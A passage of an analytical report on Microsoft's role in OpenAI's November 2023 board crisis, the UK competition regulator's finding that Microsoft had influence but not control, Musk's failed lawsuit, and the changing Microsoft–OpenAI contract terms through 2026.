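The offer and the staff letter came within hours of each other on Monday, so their timing does not help much either. What staff did earlier is better evidence. Resignations, and threats of more, had begun on Friday. In texts Field reports, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She told him it "wouldn't matter", as the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi". The exchange seems to date from Sunday night, while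 the directors were explaining their decision to her. If so, the staff had some version of the letter before Microsoft made its offer public, and added the passage about the subsidiary afterwards.

Individual researchers could have found work without Microsoft. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, was also trying to recruit them on Monday, and Google and xAI would have been glad to hire many of them. Altman could have raised money for his own company. Microsoft's offer was different because it let nearly everyone move together, under the same leaders, with the computing power to continue their work. It also spared each employee the worry of being the only one to leave.

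The offer may have weakened the directors' position in another way. In their letter, the staff claimed that the directors had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That view is defensible if destroying OpenAI would slow work that the directors thought unsafe in Altman's hands, but much harder to defend if the same people are about to resume that work inside Microsoft, without a nonprofit board above them. The offer therefore gave a director who cared only about the mission a reason to compromise.

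That is an inference, and the former directors have given simpler explanations. Sutskever told the court that he had not wanted OpenAI to be destroyed, according to the full headline of *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Toner's explanation on the podcast was also about the staff, who feared for the company and feared Altman. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that soon after the crisis she also described pressure from a company lawyer, who she said had used an "intimidation" tactic on her. Toner also blamed Murati, testifying that she "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In Toner's view, Murati could have given the decision legitimacy by telling her team how far her own complaints had contributed to it.

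All of these explanations centre on people inside OpenAI, and the staff revolt was probably the main cause of the reversal. If only Altman and Brockman had gone to Microsoft, the directors could have carried on with Shear, but they could not do so without the researchers. By offering the staff jobs, Microsoft made the revolt more dangerous to the board and very likely made it succeed faster. Without the job offers, the directors might have held out for longer or kept more of their seats, but they would still have faced a workforce that wanted them gone and a tender offer that depended on Altman.

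Microsoft may have had more power to uphold the directors' decision than to overturn it. If Nadella had backed Shear on Sunday night and refused to hire anyone from OpenAI, staff would have had to stay, scatter among competitors, or wait for Altman to find money and chips elsewhere. Some would still have left, but the directors would have had time to explain themselves and the support of OpenAI's largest investor and only supplier of computing power.

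## Did Microsoft control OpenAI, and what has changed since?

Soon after Altman's return, on 8 December 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened a merger inquiry into whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. A California court could have examined the relationship further in 2026, but it dismissed Musk's case because he had sued too late. By then the two companies had rewritten most of the contracts that gave Microsoft its influence.

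### The British tests

UK merger law covers more than ordinary takeovers and recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy materially. The next is de facto control, the ability in practice to determine that policy without owning a majority, and the highest is legal control. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. An investor that could stop OpenAI from signing a deal with a competitor would have material influence. If it could also decide which deals OpenAI signed, it would have de facto control.

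The Competition and Markets Authority accepts that no "bright line" separates the two. It looks at votes, board seats, finance and supply contracts, and asks whether one company depends so heavily on the other that it can no longer make its own decisions.

The regulator was too late to act on anything less than de facto control. It believed that Microsoft had acquired material influence with its first investment in 2019, but it did not investigate then because OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. The law generally gives the regulator four months to act after a merger is completed or the important facts come to light. In February 2023, Microsoft sent the regulator a briefing note about its new agreement, and officials decided not to investigate because they thought Microsoft's control had not changed. The events of November 2023 gave them a reason to ask whether that control had since increased.

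Microsoft conceded that it had held material influence since 2019, while OpenAI at first denied even that. In September 2024 OpenAI changed its position and complained about Microsoft's hold over "five critical inputs", which the published decision does not list. OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that needed Microsoft's approval, so it had an interest in persuading a regulator that Microsoft was too powerful. Still, it gave examples to support its complaint.

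### An influential actor, not a driver

The Competition and Markets Authority judged that Microsoft was "an influential actor" in Altman's firing and return, "rather than a driver of these events". Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI. The regulator thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that he, his executives and the staff had each played an important part. It found that Altman had consulted Microsoft about the new board, but that Microsoft's role in choosing it was "not decisive".

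The regulator had read internal documents from both companies, so its account deserves weight. The messages released in 2026 mostly support it, although "indirectly consulted" is a mild description of a text thread in which Microsoft's executives flatly rejected a candidate. The regulator redacted the passage after "not decisive", so outsiders cannot check its reasoning on that point.

The regulator looked at how the partnership worked from day to day as well as at the events of November 2023, because de facto control is a continuing ability to set a company's policy. Microsoft could have helped to restore Altman as chief executive without being able to tell him what to do afterwards.

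The regulator found that Microsoft had plenty of influence over OpenAI. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Microsoft's control of computing power had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The regulator also cites a Microsoft strategy document of 25 August 2023, less than three months before the firing, as evidence that supplying computing power gave Microsoft a way to put pressure on OpenAI. The options in the document are blank in the published text, so readers cannot tell whether Microsoft had considered anything as drastic as cutting supply.

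But OpenAI also acted against Microsoft's interests. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said directly targeted its business customers. It later made a deal with Apple and found new investors and suppliers. The Apple deal is weaker evidence of independence, because Microsoft seems to have been content with it. On balance, the regulator concluded that Microsoft used its influence to align OpenAI's plans with its own, but could not decide them.

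### How much the later changes mattered

The partnership changed considerably during the fifteen-month inquiry. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, including more than $1 billion from the investment firm Thrive Capital. Microsoft contributed $750 million, about a ninth of the total, according to the January 2026 ruling on FindLaw; the British decision omits its contribution. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft remained the only host for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on its models. It also let OpenAI build extra capacity for research and training, which made possible Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion.

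The Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy in March 2025. It said it had reached this conclusion "particularly in light of recent developments" that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing. It did not rule separately on November 2023, when Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier and by far its largest source of money. Its account of that week suggests that it would probably not have found control then either, but the case would have been closer.

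Foxglove, a British campaign group, complained that the regulator had delayed a decision for more than a year and then cleared the partnership within weeks of the government appointing a former Amazon executive as its chair. The timing does not show that the new chair affected the decision, which the contract changes are enough to explain. A more serious objection is that a slow inquiry gives companies time to alter the arrangements under review. But a regulator worried about OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft might consider a reduction in that dependence a success.

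The regulator had worried that Microsoft could restrict competitors' access to OpenAI's models, but once it found that it had no jurisdiction, it did not have to decide whether the partnership harmed competition. It stated that its decision was not a finding that "no competition concerns arise".

### The observer seat

The crisis gave Microsoft one formal right, to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board meetings. OpenAI announced this on 29 November 2023, when its new board took office, though the Competition and Markets Authority dates the right to December.

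The observer seat only partly addressed Nadella's complaint about surprises. An observer learns what directors discuss at meetings, but the four who fired Altman had not needed a meeting. Microsoft would have heard more about OpenAI's ordinary business, but not necessarily about another plan like theirs.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024. It told OpenAI in a letter that the new board had made significant progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Many commentators suspected that the real reason was antitrust. The British inquiry was still open, and officials in Brussels and Washington were also examining partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. Both explanations could be true, but the second accounts better for the timing. British officials consider board representation when they assess control, and a seat without a vote added little for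 a company whose executives already spoke to OpenAI's managers regularly. The British regulator later cited the loss of the seat as one sign that Microsoft's influence was limited, so giving it up probably helped Microsoft's case.

### Musk's claim against Microsoft

Musk's lawsuit alleged that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit to which he had given about $38 million into a commercial business, and that Microsoft had knowingly helped. By the time of the trial, this allegation of knowing help was the only claim left against Microsoft, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing. Under California law, Musk had to show that Microsoft knew of the breach and gave "substantial assistance or encouragement", but he did not have to prove that it controlled OpenAI.

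Before the trial, Microsoft contested only whether it knew about duties to Musk. No witness had testified that anyone told Microsoft about them, and OpenAI had assured it in their contracts that the deals would not break any obligation to a third party. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers still found enough evidence for a jury to consider, according to the ruling on FindLaw. In 2018, Scott had written that he could not imagine OpenAI's big donors had funded an open effort so that its founders could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Notes from a Microsoft meeting in October 2020 include the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the judge took to refer to OpenAI. In 2022, Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

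All this evidence predates the firing. At the trial, Musk's lawyers added the November 2023 messages, and used the discussion of possible directors to argue that Microsoft had helped to reshape the nonprofit's board for commercial ends. Nadella replied that he had only been giving advice. Helping Altman to return and objecting to possible directors might count as assistance, but messages from 2023 are weak evidence of what Microsoft knew when it invested in 2019 and 2021.

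The jury did not weigh these arguments. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had missed a three-year time limit. Field (2026) explains that the jurors found two claims out of time and that a third failed because it depended on one of them. The third was evidently the claim against Microsoft, which could not be liable for assisting a breach that Musk could no longer sue over. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its unanimous verdict and dismissed the claims, according to the German broadcaster DW.

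Musk sued in August 2024, so he had to show that he had not discovered the alleged wrong before August 2021 and had no good reason to. He said he understood it only in 2023, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment. But in September 2020 he had written publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". The jurors did not have to give reasons, but that statement probably weakened his case.

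Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Microsoft welcomed the verdict, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal or whether the judge has issued a fuller written ruling. She had left a group of competition claims for a second phase of the case, including one under the main US merger statute. The May verdict did not address that claim, which is closer to the question the British regulator asked.

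### The 2025 restructuring

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. In November 2024 Musk had asked the court to block an early version of the plan, and Gonzalez Rogers had refused. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent, because its investors had held a veto since 2019.

The veto gave Microsoft more bargaining power than its wording suggests. In October 2024 OpenAI told the Competition and Markets Authority that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence over other matters, which the published decision does not name. The regulator classed the right as a normal investor protection, but said the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with "a high degree of influence". The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 and a final agreement the next month. The day after the final agreement,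 Nadella said on Microsoft's earnings call that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and that Microsoft had "roughly 10Xed" its investment.

Microsoft exchanged its capped profit rights for ordinary equity of about 27%. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*), and employees and other investors hold most of the rest. Although Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the foundation's, only the foundation appoints the board.

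The foundation can also remove the directors of the public benefit corporation, and those directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft has no right to do either, so OpenAI's directors can still legally fire Altman without asking it. In practice, the foundation is not a very independent check on those directors, because nearly all the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect.

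### The terms in late 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI amended the October agreement after six months. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and OpenAI announced that Amazon's cloud would be the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced the amended agreement, which removed the obstacle to the Amazon deal by letting OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud.

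| | November 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud supply | Azure only | API on Azure only, until AGI or through 2030 | Any cloud, but new products come to Azure first unless it cannot support them |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, apart from OpenAI's own rights; AGI excluded | Exclusive until AGI or through 2030 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue | Share of revenue until AGI or through 2030 | Same share through 2030, up to a fixed total |
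| Microsoft's financial interest | Capped profits | About 27% of the equity | Equity, with no cap |
| Microsoft's right to appoint directors | None | None | None |

OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and Microsoft no longer pays a share in return. OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress, so they would continue even if its board declared that the company had reached AGI. The board has therefore lost much of the bargaining power that the AGI clause gave it. Microsoft has also lost its exclusivity.

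Microsoft's stake is now probably somewhat below 27%. Its annual report for the year to 30 June 2026 shows that its share of OpenAI fell during the year because of the restructuring and later fundraising. Amazon had completed its investment by the end of July and held roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. If Amazon received new shares and Microsoft bought none, that alone would reduce Microsoft's stake from 27% to a little under 26%.

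Microsoft gave up exclusive rights, but its profit is no longer capped, and its smaller stake could be worth far more than its old profit rights. OpenAI has filed confidentially to list its shares, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* values the company at $852 billion. At that price, Microsoft's 27% would be worth about $230 billion, compared with a maximum of $92 billion under the original caps before any annual increases.

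According to the same annual report, Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of its $13 billion commitment by June 2026. More than $1 billion was therefore still outstanding about two and a half years after the firing, which makes it more believable that much of the money was unpaid in November 2023.

OpenAI has also become a very large customer of Microsoft. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, nearly twice the total it had promised to invest, and OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that year, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). OpenAI can now buy computing power and raise money elsewhere, so a threat by Microsoft to withdraw either would be much weaker than in 2023, and Microsoft would have more to lose by carrying it out.
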